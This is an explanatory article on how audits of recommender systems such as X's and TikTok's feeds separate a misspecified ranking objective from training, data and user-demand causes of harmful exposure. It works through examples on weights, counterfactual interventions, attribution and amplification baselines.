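# How audits of deployed recommender systems separate a wrong objective from faults of training and data

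## How a recommender ranks and learns, and where harm can enter

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as posts in a social media feed, the next video in an app, or products on a shop's front page. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes these systems as the engine of Facebook and YouTube, and TikTok as running almost purely on one. A video platform holds millions of items and a phone screen shows one or two, so the order determines most of what people see.

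Some of what recommender systems show users harms them. *Evaluating recommender systems* (2023), a review by Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence for the British regulator Ofcom, gathered studies in which design choices raised users' exposure to self-harm, eating-disorder and extreme content. The reviewers added that design is only part of the cause, since some researchers find that movement towards worse material is more common among users already inclined to look for it. An audit has to find out how much design and users' inclinations each contribute. Bekavac and Mayer explain in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly EU users to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, and lists the design of recommender systems as a factor in those risks. The DSA also requires these platforms to undergo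 independent audits and to open non-public data to regulators and vetted researchers.

### One request, step by step

In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) became the first very large platform to publish its recommender code in detail, and it has released more since, so its feed is a convenient example. No two systems are the same, as Pattrn's reviewers stress, but most large ones go through similar steps.

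When a user opens the app, the recommender first uses lightweight models and simple rules to shortlist candidate posts, because scoring every post for every user would take far too much computation. Bekavac and Mayer put X's shortlist at about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the system finds the rest through models of users' interests and past interactions. A post that misses the shortlist cannot appear, however well it would have scored. Filters before and after scoring remove posts that are too old, already seen by the user, or flagged for safety.

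A ranking model then predicts how likely the user is to take each possible action on each remaining post, such as liking it, replying, sharing it, muting the author or reporting it. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walkthrough of the code that X released in August 2026, counts about sixty predictions per post, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. A formula combines the predictions into a single score for each post, and the system sorts the posts by score.

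X adjusts the sorted list before showing it as a feed. According to JOPR's reading, it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. It also lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, so that the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and none keeps less than 25%. It may raise a low-exposure post from a small account to around fifteenth place, and a last step spreads similar posts apart. X keeps fifty posts but shows only thirty-five, so that it can replace any that late visibility checks remove. Engineers wrote most of these adjustments by hand, and any of them can move harmful material up or down independently of the ranking model.

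While the user scrolls, the platform logs what it displayed, where, and what the user did. A thorough log also includes the logged propensity, the probability with which the system showed that item at that moment. Engineers later retrain the ranking model on these records to keep its predictions current with recent behaviour. This creates a feedback loop in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour becomes the next training data. The records contain reactions only to posts that the system displayed.

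Lum and Lazovich, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe another path through the loop. What people see affects whom they follow, and the accounts they follow affect later rankings. Search results and "who to follow" suggestions also affect the feed by influencing whom people follow, although neither is part of the ranking model. The essay concludes that "the algorithm" is the entire system, which is a problem for auditors who planned to examine only one model.

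Engineers also create a slower feedback loop when they decide which new components to keep. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes a new source of candidates that TikTok tried in A/B tests, experiments in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions of the system. Both launch results are for engagement, meaning users' measurable reactions. Engagement with the type of content the new source served rose by about 4.1%, and general engagement rose by 0.0111%. If a company keeps components because they raise engagement, then engagement influences the shortlist as well as the ranking, and the weights in the ranking formula won't show its influence on the shortlist.

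### The weighted score

In its simplest form the score of a post is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action, and each w is the weight the platform gives to that action. The most important distinction for an audit is the one Li and Gao (2026) draw in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* between the probabilities, which are forecasts and can be right or wrong, and the weights. The weights are the platform's judgement of how much each action is worth, so data can't make them accurate or inaccurate.

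Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade-press article, lists the weights in X's August release: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. The system multiplies each weight by the chance that this particular viewer will take that action, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. X's developers added this correction to the code a day after the release, after some readers had divided 234 by 0.5 and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

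Changing the weights a platform gives its predictions can change the ranking even when the predictions stay the same, as an invented example with two videos shows. The recommender predicts that a calm video has a 0.30 chance of being watched to the end and a 0.60 chance of satisfying the user, by the user's own later account. For a distressing video, the chances are 0.50 and 0.20. If the platform puts a weight of 1 on watching to the end and 0 on satisfaction, the distressing video ranks first, with a score of 0.50 to 0.30. If the platform raises the satisfaction weight to w, the calm video scores 0.30 + 0.60w and the distressing one 0.50 + 0.20w, so the calm video ranks first once w exceeds 0.5. At a weight of 0.6, the calm video scores 0.66 and the distressing one 0.62.

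Suppose instead that the distressing video's true chance of being watched to the end is 0.25, but the model has wrongly learned that it is 0.50. With all the weight on watching, the user gets the same feed as before, with the distressing video on top. If the forecast had been right, the same weights would have put the calm video first, by 0.30 to 0.25.

| Video | Watched to the end | Satisfies the user | Score with satisfaction weight 0 | Score with satisfaction weight 0.6 |
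|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Distressing, as the model predicts | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Distressing, if the true watching chance is 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Adding the predictions together is also a design choice. Li and Gao point out that it lets a high chance of quick likes make up for a low chance of replies. They rebuilt X's 2023 ranking in a simulation, calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election, and tried different weights. Changing the weights did little to shrink the exposure advantage of posts linking to low-credibility sites, and sometimes widened it. Holding posts back until their predicted replies and quotations passed a threshold did shrink it. The result comes from a reconstruction, not X's live feed, but it gives auditors good reason to examine how the score combines predictions as well as the weights.

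### Three senses of "objective"

People often mean different things by a recommender's objective. The intended goal is what the system ought to achieve, by the standard of users, the company's promises or the law. These standards can conflict, so an auditor has to say which one applies. The stated objective is what the company says the system optimises, typically something like relevance. The deployed objective is what the running system actually scores and ranks by, including the weight on each predicted user action.

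Published code is a company's very detailed statement of its deployed objective, but outsiders cannot confirm that it is the code the company runs, as Bekavac and Mayer note. They also found 13 places in X's 2025 release where live code depended on a model, service, list or setting that the release did not contain. For instance, the release showed the 0.75 multiplier for unfollowed accounts, but only as a default that X could override in production. The August 2026 release supplied many of the missing values, including the weights, but outsiders still have to take X's word that these are the values in use.

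The deployed objective also changes over time. Narayanan observed in 2023, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, that platforms adjust their ranking weights frequently, and X has since changed its own. Li and Gao report that the reply weight was 13.5 in the 2023 code and 5.0 in August 2026, a fall from 27 times the weight of a like to 10 times. The best record of the months since then is Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of successive releases, so its figures need some caution. Mick reports that the "not interested" weight went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, while the like weight rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Only relative sizes affect the order of posts, so the penalty fell relative to a like, from about 86 times its weight to about 79, but rose relative to a copied link, whose weight stayed at 20.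 An audit that collects feeds in August and reads the weights in December may be comparing two different systems.

### Where a harm can come from

Objective misspecification is a gap between the deployed objective and the intended goal that would do harm even if every prediction were accurate. The first version of the two-video example is a pure case. A probable real case comes from a survey of 715 X users, reported in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The researchers asked people about their values and compared the posts in their "Following" and algorithmic "For You" feeds. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts at odds with a user's values. The researchers' explanation is that people engage more with content they disagree with, so a system that rewards engagement will show them such content. If that is right, better predictions would make the mismatch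 worse. The explanation is a plausible inference, since the study compared feeds but did not alter any weights.

A learning artifact is an effect that the objective did not call for, such as the mislearned 0.50. One of the two ways this error could have arisen is through training dynamics, meaning how the model changes as it is fitted and repeatedly retrained, including on behaviour it has influenced. Perhaps the system first showed the distressing video to a few people who like such videos, they watched it through, and the retrained model predicted the same interest for everyone. Researchers study such loops by simulation and by retraining models.

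The other source is the platform's data. Perhaps the app plays videos automatically and logs one as watched to the end even though the user has put the phone down. That would be a data-collection artifact, a distortion caused by how behaviour is recorded or sampled, in the platform's training data. Retraining would not fix it, because each new model would learn from the same faulty record.

Whether a preference appears in the code or in the trained model does not settle whether the objective or the training is at fault. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from a German media research institute, argues that X's political slant has moved from the source code into the model. According to the commentary, the model learned in training that posts with many likes and replies are probably interesting, and populist and right-wing accounts draw a disproportionate share of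 those with insults and outrage. If this account is correct and the insulting posts draw the replies the model predicts, then the predictions are sound and the trouble lies in how much X rewards a reply, even though the slant appears only in the learned model. It would be a learning artifact if the model predicted more replies than those posts receive.

Two more possible explanations for the exposure lie largely outside the recommender system. One is the user's own demand. The person may watch and search for distressing videos, and would find them even on a platform with no recommendations. The other is the supply of content. After a disaster, most new uploads about it may be distressing, so any method of choosing among them will show many. Neither is quite independent of the recommender, since people acquire tastes from what they see and creators make what reaches an audience. But an auditor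 who ignores both will blame the system for harms that would have occurred without it.

The apparent harm may also result from an error in the audit. An automated account that watches every video to the end behaves like few real people, so it may receive a feed that hardly anyone else gets. Volunteers who share their viewing histories may be unusually heavy users. These distortions are also data-collection artifacts, but they are in the auditor's data and do not call for any change to the platform.

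These distinctions matter because each fault needs a different remedy. A misspecified objective calls for different weights or a different way of combining the predictions. A harmful training process calls for changes to retraining, such as changing how often it happens or showing some posts at random so that the model also learns about posts it would not have ranked highly. Faulty records call for repairs to the logs. A remedy for the wrong fault may do nothing. For example, if people really do watch the distressing video half the time, cleaning the logs will leave the prediction at 0.50 and the video at the top of the ranking.

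The wrong remedy can also seem to work. With the mislearned forecast, raising the satisfaction weight to 0.6 puts the calm video first, by 0.66 to 0.62, and anyone checking that pair would report the problem solved. But the model would still overestimate the distressing video's chance of being watched by a factor of two. If the calm video's satisfaction chance were 0.50 instead of 0.60, it would score 0.60, and the distressing video would rank first again with 0.62.

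## Why the same harm fits several causes, and what would tell them apart

When an auditor finds that 20% of the videos in a feed are harmful, the ranking weights, the training, the logs and the users have all contributed to that figure. Quite different combinations of them could have produced the same 20%. To tell the combinations apart, the auditor has to vary something and see whether the figure changes.

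### Exposure as a function of four inputs

Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, write a recommendation as A(D, τ), where D is the training data, τ is the information the system has about one user, and A is the algorithm. Their A combines the objective with the training process. An auditor who wants to separate the two can write exposure to harm as

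H = f(O, T, D, U)

H is the harmful share of the feed and O is the deployed objective. T is the training process, including how often the model retrains and the random choices in each training run. D is the platform's training data, and U is what users do. The supply of videos, the filters and the hand-written adjustments also affect H, and an auditor who suspects one of them can add it as an input. The function describes a single moment, because the feedback loop changes U and D over time.

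Akpinar and colleagues argue that no metric based on the output alone can assess the algorithm. In one of their examples, an Instagram user watches only dog videos, even when the app suggests other things. That user's feed may look the same as that of someone with wide interests whom the system has wrongly classified as a dog lover.

### One feed, several explanations

The two-video example has the same problem. The distressing video came first whether the forecast of 0.50 was right or wrong, so collecting more of the same feeds would not have shown which it was.

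Researchers call this problem underspecification when it occurs in trained models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. The paper's simplest illustration is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, which is one divided by the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day and an infectious period of 10 days give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so do a transmission rate of 0.7 and a period of 2 days, so both pairs fit early case counts equally well. In the paper's simulation, two such pairs predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

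The same researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On the standard test, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Equally accurate models can thus behave differently on cases that the accuracy test hardly covers, so a platform's good accuracy figures don't rule out a learning artifact.

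Objectives are also hard to infer from behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that several reward functions, the numerical scores that an agent tries to maximise, can fit the same behaviour even when the observer has infinite data. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as not knowing the absolute size of X's weights. It matters more if posts that attract many reports never reach the feed, because an observer of the feed then can't work out how large the penalty for a report is.

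*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer cannot uniquely split a person's behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it. Someone who always picks the best option by one standard behaves exactly like someone who always picks the worst option by the opposite standard. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because absurd splits are among the simplest. By analogy, an auditor who finds a feed full of distressing videos could be looking at a competent system that pursues engagement or an incompetent one that pursues satisfaction.

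The analogy is inexact in a way that helps the auditor, because a platform's engineers can read the ranking weights, while nobody can directly read a person's goal. An auditor who sees the weights in use knows O and has only the other inputs left to infer.

### Defining a cause by changing it

The effect of the objective is the difference that a new objective makes while everything else stays the same:

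effect of the objective = f(O, T, D, U) − f(O′, T, D, U)

O′ is the alternative objective. The auditor can define the effects of training, data and user behaviour in the same way, by changing one and holding the rest fixed. Each definition compares the observed feed with a counterfactual, the feed that would have appeared if that one thing had been different.

The size of the effect depends on the alternative objective, O′. Raising the satisfaction weight to 0.6 may remove much less harm than ranking posts by date, so a statement about "the effect of the objective" is incomplete unless the auditor names O′. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixing such choices in advance in an "accountability contract", which names the disputed outcome, the parts of the system under examination, the permitted change to each part, and the later stages that the auditor must run again. Removing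 one source of candidates, for example, changes the shortlist and therefore the ranking, so an auditor who kept the old ranking would be studying a system that the platform would never run.

Holding the other inputs fixed is hard because, if a new objective runs for a month, the feedback loop changes U and D as well. The auditor can freeze the model and the logs to measure the immediate effect, or let the loop run to measure the total effect, but should report which. Controlled experiments don't entirely remove the difficulty. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows that A/B testing and dividing a system into modules can lead engineers to leave out variables that influence both what the system shows and how users respond. Leaving them out biases estimates of a recommendation's effect, even though the platform recorded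 them.

### The causal framework of Sharma and colleagues

*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a general method for audits of this kind. It uses a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The graph includes a user's true preferences, the user's history with the system, other users' histories, the current recommendations and the user's feedback. The auditor then specifies an intervention, an outcome, and a metric that turns the outcome into a number.

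Their paper discusses three interventions. An auditor can change the recommendations and measure how users react. The auditor can also change other users' data to see how far one user's ratings or recommendations depend on it, or change a user's own reactions to see how much control that person has over the feed. To measure this control, the paper defines reachability, the highest probability of receiving a given item that a user could achieve by rating things differently. It also defines stability, which is low when another user's ratings can greatly change what this user sees.

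The framework covers U well and D in part. An auditor can edit past ratings, retrain the system and compare the recommendations. This changes the training data, but the paper uses it to represent different behaviour, not to repair a faulty log. The graph doesn't represent the objective or the training process separately. An auditor who changes the recommendations directly can learn how a feed affects people, but not whether the weights or the training produced that feed.

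Sharma and colleagues compare two kinds of model, using a public set of about a million film ratings. A matrix factorisation model, which represents each user and film as a short list of numbers, gave users more reachability. A recurrent neural network, which reads each history as a sequence, gave them more stability. Comparing the two amounts to intervening on the model's design, although the graph does not represent that design separately. An auditor can add O and T to the graph, with arrows into the recommendations, and use the same method.

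### Two faults in one feed

Suppose an auditor can run a platform's system with a new objective, with repaired training data, or with both. The invented figures below give the share of recommendations that are harmful in each case.

| | Data as logged | Data repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed objective | 20% | 15% |
| New objective | 12% | 6% |

Changing the objective first reduces the share from 20% to 12%, a fall of 8 points. If the auditor repairs the data first, the share falls 5 points to 15%, and changing the objective then reduces it by 9 points to 6%. Repairing the data after changing the objective removes 6 points. Both changes together remove 14 points, one more than the total of 13 that they remove when each is made alone.

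The extra point is an interaction. *Effects of intravenous human albumin, enteral cilostazol, and combination therapy*, a medical paper on two treatments, calculates additive interaction the same way, by subtracting the two separate risk reductions from the combined one. For this feed, that gives 14 − 8 − 5 = 1. The size of the interaction depends on the scale. The new objective alone leaves 60% of the harm and the repaired data alone leaves 75%, so if the two proportions multiplied, 45% of the harm would remain, or 9% of the feed. The actual figure is 6% of the feed, so the interaction is 3 points on the multiplicative scale.

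Testing one change at a time would miss the interaction, and for individual items it can miss nearly all the causes. Li and colleagues built a film recommender with nine retrieval routes, each a different method of proposing candidates, and asked why *Mary Poppins* was missing from one user's top ten. Switching off one route, which had not proposed the film, made no difference. Switching off three other routes instead also left the film out. When all four were off, *Mary Poppins* rose to sixth place, because the first route had been supporting competing films. Across 258,809 such cases from three datasets, switching off one control at a time found only 0.36% to 7.45% of the controls that could change the result, either alone or after others were switched off.

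Dividing the change between the objective and the data requires a rule for splitting their interaction. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) replace a system's old mechanisms with new ones in every possible order and average each mechanism's contribution. This average, called the Shapley value in game theory, gives 8.5 points to the objective and 5.5 to the data in the example. The contributions always add up to the total change, and an input that never affects the result gets zero. The number of runs grows quickly with the number of inputs. Four inputs can be replaced in 24 orders, which requires running 16 combinations.

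The average is a reasonable convention, but no change the platform could make has an effect of 8.5 points, since changing the objective removes either 8 or 9. A single percentage is even less informative, because the objective's share of the original harm is 40%, 42.5% or 45%, depending on the rule, and its average share of the harm that the two changes together remove is 61%.

Epidemiologists encounter this difficulty in real data. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites estimates that attribute 39.1% of deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass and 7.3% to chewing tobacco. These add up to 115.8%. A death that required both smoking and drinking counts towards both, since removing either would have prevented it.

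Neither the new objective nor the repaired data explains the remaining 6%. It may come from the training process, from what users look for, from the supply of videos, or from the auditor's mistakes in labelling videos as harmful. A still better objective may also remove some of it.

### What each cause predicts

The table compares the main explanations under five tests. In the freezing test, one copy of the model stops retraining while a control copy continues. The repair test corrects the logs and retrains the model. The seed test retrains it on the same data with different random choices. In the last test, users stop watching and searching for the harmful material. Each cell gives the expected change in the harmful share if that row's cause acts alone.

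| Cause | New objective | Retraining frozen | Repaired data | Different random seed | Altered user behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified objective | Falls | Little change | Little change, or rises as predictions improve | Similar in every run | Falls if users do less of what the weights reward |
| Feedback loop | May fall, then return | Stops growing, while the control's share grows | Little change if the records were accurate | May vary, and runs drift apart over time | Falls slowly, as the model retrains |
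| Chance in one training run | May fall | Little change | May change, because the model trains again | Varies widely between runs | Hard to predict |
| Faulty platform records | Falls if the new formula relies less on the faulty signal | Little change | Falls | Similar in every run | Little change if the log misses the new behaviour |
| Users' own demand | May fall in the feed while searches rise | Little change | Little change | Similar in every run | Falls |

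The new-objective column is the least decisive, although it seems the most direct, since the share can fall in every row. In the two-video example, raising the satisfaction weight hid the mislearned forecast in the same way. Ranking experiments therefore show what a new objective would achieve, but showing that the old one was at fault also requires other tests.

Combining tests works because each leaves different things uncertain. Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for reward functions, showing that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity when each settles something the other leaves open. For example, a misspecified objective and faulty records look alike under the freezing and seed tests, but repairing the data separates them. To check for an error in their own data, auditors can recruit different volunteers or reprogram the test accounts while the platform stays the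 same. If the harmful share changes, the original figure depended on the sample.

Auditors should run the seed test early, because it shows how large a difference chance alone can make. *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (Shamir and Lin, 2022) reports that in Google's production systems, two models with the same design, training data and average accuracy could differ on individual items by 20% or more of the predicted engagement rate. More training data did not remove the differences, and they grew when each model's recommendations supplied its next training data. Setting the same starting values doesn't remove them either, because training runs in parallel on many machines and small differences in timing can change the result. For very large systems, Shamir and Lin found that comparing two copies was enough to measure the disagreement.

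Without that comparison, an auditor may mistake chance for a cause. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examined, outside recommender systems, how missing demographic labels affect the method an audit recommends for making a model fairer. Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but keeping all the labels and changing only the random seed changed it in 53.8%. The repair test has the same weakness because it also involves retraining the model. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (2022) found that even minor random changes to interaction data alter recommendations. For a fair control, the auditor would retrain the model on the unrepaired logs, ideally several times. If those controls ranged from 17% to 23% harmful, a single result of 15% after the repair would be weak evidence of a data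 fault, and the one-point interaction would be meaningless.

### When engagement is both the objective and the only record

The hardest case to classify is a platform that ranks by engagement and records nothing else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, analyse a platform that wants to make users happy but can observe only their engagement. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it, when the guest would have liked the bowl taken away.

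Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. After each video, the impulsive self takes over with probability p and plays the next one. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides, and it wants to continue with probability q until it has had enough. If the thoughtful self considers visits worthwhile overall, the average session length works out as

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term counts the videos the user wanted, and the second counts those watched on impulse afterwards. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, a session averages 11 videos, of which the user wanted 10. Suppose a change to the feed raises the average to 19. The platform's log would show the same average whether better videos had raised q to about 0.944, so that the user wanted 18 of the 19, or more compulsive videos had raised p to 0.9, so that the user still wanted only 10.

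Changing one input at a time cannot separate the causes here. Suppose the harmful share is 20%. It stays at 20% if the platform starts asking users whether they are satisfied but gives the answers no weight, or if it gives satisfaction a weight but has no answers from which to predict it. With both changes, the share falls to 8%. Each change accounts for none of the fall if it comes first and all 12 points if it comes second, so the Shapley value, which averages over the two orders, gives each 6 points. The split would be equal whatever the size of the fall, so an auditor learns nothing from it about this particular platform.

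The case still counts as objective misspecification because the harm would remain even if every prediction of engagement were accurate. The log is incomplete, but it records engagement correctly. This classification doesn't imply bad intent. The remedy has to include new data as well as new weights.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) lists signals that researchers have used to look beyond engagement, including whether users return, surveys about individual items, and "show me less of this" buttons. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the user's thoughtful self decides whether to open the app, so return visits provide information that session length does not. Real people also open apps out of habit, so the surveys and the button are better evidence of what they want.

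### When a regulator can act without knowing the split

Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity about a reward function does not matter if every candidate leads to the same decision. A regulator can apply the same test to the causes of a harm. Suppose the regulator wants to reduce the harmful share in the worked example to less than 10%. The new objective alone leaves 12% and the repaired data alone leaves 15%, but both together leave 6%. The regulator can require both changes, or require the result and let the platform choose how to reach it, without deciding whether the objective accounts for 8, 8.5 or 9 percentage points of the harmful share. If the target were 13%, the new objective would be enough by itself.

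In both cases the regulator needs to know what a remedy would achieve. Epidemiologists distinguish this from dividing blame among causes. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* notes that researchers sometimes calculate shares only to summarise what they know about causes, with no intervention in mind. *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions* (Gonçalves and Suzuki, 2026) adds that an exposure's effect can differ between groups, so an overall figure depends on how common each group is. A new objective that cuts the average from 20% to 12% might do nothing for teenagers, so a regulator concerned with teenagers should measure its effect on them.

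Identifying the cause matters more when the possible causes call for conflicting remedies. If users' own demand explains most of the exposure, changing the weights may only lead people to search for the same material instead of finding it in the feed. If a feedback loop is responsible, a new objective may work for a month and then fail as the model retrains. The cause also matters when a regulator wants to establish that a company misdescribed its objective, since a low harmful share after a repair would not prove that. Where the remedy is cheap and reversible, the regulator can require it as a trial and measure the result, which also fills a missing cell in the table of harmful shares.

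## Choosing the outcome, the baseline and the population

Before reporting that 20% of a feed is harmful, an auditor has to decide which videos count as harmful, whose feeds to collect and for how long. To claim that the recommender raised the figure, the auditor also needs a baseline, an alternative feed to compare with the observed one. These choices can decide the result, since the same ranking can seem to suppress a party's posts by one measure and promote them by another.

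### From a vague risk to a testable scenario

The risks that the DSA requires platforms to assess, such as harm to users' mental well-being, are too broad to test. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) proposes a four-step process for narrowing them down. Auditors first study the platform and involve people who know it or may be harmed by it. They then define scenarios, choose and carry out measurements, and report the results.

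A scenario names the affected party, that party's relevant characteristics, the harm, the part of the platform involved and any wider effect on society. In the brief's main example, TikTok's "For You" feed shows too many videos about self-harm to a young adult in a temporary personal crisis, which might worsen a general mental health crisis among young adults. An audit of the feed can test only exposure to the videos. Surveys and clinical research are needed to determine whether the videos made anyone's mental health worse.

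Meßmer and Degeling point out that auditors must also define "too many". A complete version of the scenario might use accounts registered to people aged 18 to 25, which pause on videos about depression and scroll the "For You" feed for 60 minutes a day over 14 days. Exposure would count as excessive if more than 5% of the videos on at least three of those days described or showed self-harm. The ages and the daily hour come from the brief. The other numbers are invented, and a real auditor would have to justify them and fix them before collecting any data, because it is easy to find a threshold that a platform fails once the results are in.

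Most auditors will think of more scenarios than they can test. Meßmer and Degeling sort scenarios into high and normal priority by the number of people at risk, whether the harm is reversible, what remedies exist and whether the platform already has safeguards. They advise against multiplying a probability by a severity score, a method used in some other kinds of audit, because nobody can determine the probabilities objectively.

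The auditor then has to label the videos. Hashtags are a poor guide because users may switch to new ones when a platform bans the old ones. A count based on the old hashtags would then fall even if the videos remained. Classifiers also make mistakes, which matter most when the harmful material is rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of self-harm videos but also flags 3% of harmless ones. If the true share of self-harm videos is 1% in the baseline feed and 2% in the recommended feed, the classifier will flag 3.9% and 4.7% of the videos. The auditor would report an increase of 22% when the true increase is 100%. This understatement is an artifact of the auditor's data collection, and checking a random sample of videos by hand would reveal it.

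### Counting people and counting showings

Amplification is how much more often a feed shows certain content than the baseline would. There are two common ways to calculate it, for a set of posts T and a group of users U on a given day. Reach amplification counts people:

reach amplification = (users in U who saw any post from T in the recommended feed) ÷ (users in U who saw any in the baseline feed) − 1

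Impression amplification counts showings:

impression amplification = (times the recommended feed showed U a post from T) ÷ (times the baseline feed did) − 1

With either formula, 0% means no difference from the baseline and 100% means twice as much. The two formulas can give results with opposite signs. Suppose ten users would each see one self-harm video in the baseline feed, but the recommended feed shows ten to each of four users and none to the other six. Reach falls from 10 people to 4, an amplification of −60%, while impressions rise from 10 to 40, an amplification of +300%. Four people who each see ten such videos are probably a greater worry than ten people who each see one, so an auditor with this scenario should not rely on reach. Counting the users who pass the threshold for excessive exposure would be better still, but neither formula does this.

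A large percentage increase can also be a small change if the baseline is low. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024, each controlled by an AI agent with a set persona. They compared the "For You" feed with the "Following" feed, which shows the newest posts first. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the "Following" feed and political posts 38.0%. The "For You" feed amplified toxic posts by 39.2%, or about 1.5 percentage points, and political posts by 14.2%, or about 5.4 percentage points.

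### No baseline is neutral

Most audits of social media use reverse chronological order as the baseline, usually with posts only from accounts the user follows. This baseline is simple, and several platforms once used it for everyone. It also favours people who post often, because an account that posts twenty times a day gets twenty times as many places in the feed as one that posts once. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a model to the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022, and estimated that an account's visibility there rose less than proportionally with its posting. A feed like that, compared with chronological order, will seem to amplify politicians who post rarely and suppress those who post constantly, whatever their politics.

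A chronological feed also depends on whom people follow, and the recommender has influenced that. In a simulation for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lum and Lazovich show that this influence can hide amplification completely. They created 100 accounts with interests drawn from the same distribution and gave some of them an unearned boost in the ranking. Users had a 5% chance of following each account they were shown. After 50 rounds, the boosted accounts had gained so many followers that chronological order favoured them as much as the ranking did, and the measured amplification was zero however large the boost. Without the biased history, a large boost would have registered as about four times the baseline exposure. In another run, the boost was reduced after the first 50 rounds, and the favoured accounts then appeared to be suppressed.

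The two feeds being compared often differ in more than the order of posts. As Morosini and colleagues note, X's "For You" feed includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, so the difference between the feeds reflects both the ranking and a larger pool of candidates. An auditor also can't assume that users don't want whatever the ranking adds. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, point out that users might prefer the more emotional posts from the accounts they follow, but have no way to ask for them.

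Following matters less on TikTok, so researchers have had to build other baselines there. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) took one of its two baseline rates from automated accounts with a different interest. For accounts interested in gaming, for example, the baseline could be the share of gaming videos shown to accounts interested in food. Comparing accounts with this baseline shows how strongly the feed responds to an interest, but it can't show how much TikTok promotes gaming videos to everybody, because the same recommender produced the baseline.

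Random selection removes the recommender's influence, but its results still depend on what the catalogue contains. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compared recommendations with users' own histories. In a film dataset where few items carried content warnings, random selection gave people fewer flagged items than they had chosen. In a fan-fiction dataset with many more warnings, random selection amplified flagged works more than any other method tested. An auditor who treats random selection as harmless would get opposite impressions from the two catalogues.

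A popularity baseline shows everyone the same widely seen or widely clicked items. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of news recommendations, built three such baselines. One ranked articles by how often they appeared in other users' recommendations that day, one by clicks on the previous day, and one by clicks over the previous week. Popularity partly reflects earlier recommendations, so the baseline can contain the same bias the auditor is looking for. The paper presents its comparisons with these baselines as descriptive, not as estimates of what personalisation caused.

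The DSA gives auditors of very large platforms another possible baseline, the feed users see when they opt out of personalisation. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) explains that Articles 27(3) and 38 require these platforms to let users modify personalisation or opt out of it. The opt-out feed is real and available to outsiders, but the law does not prescribe its order. It could be chronological on one platform and based on popularity on another, which would make the two platforms' amplification figures hard to compare.

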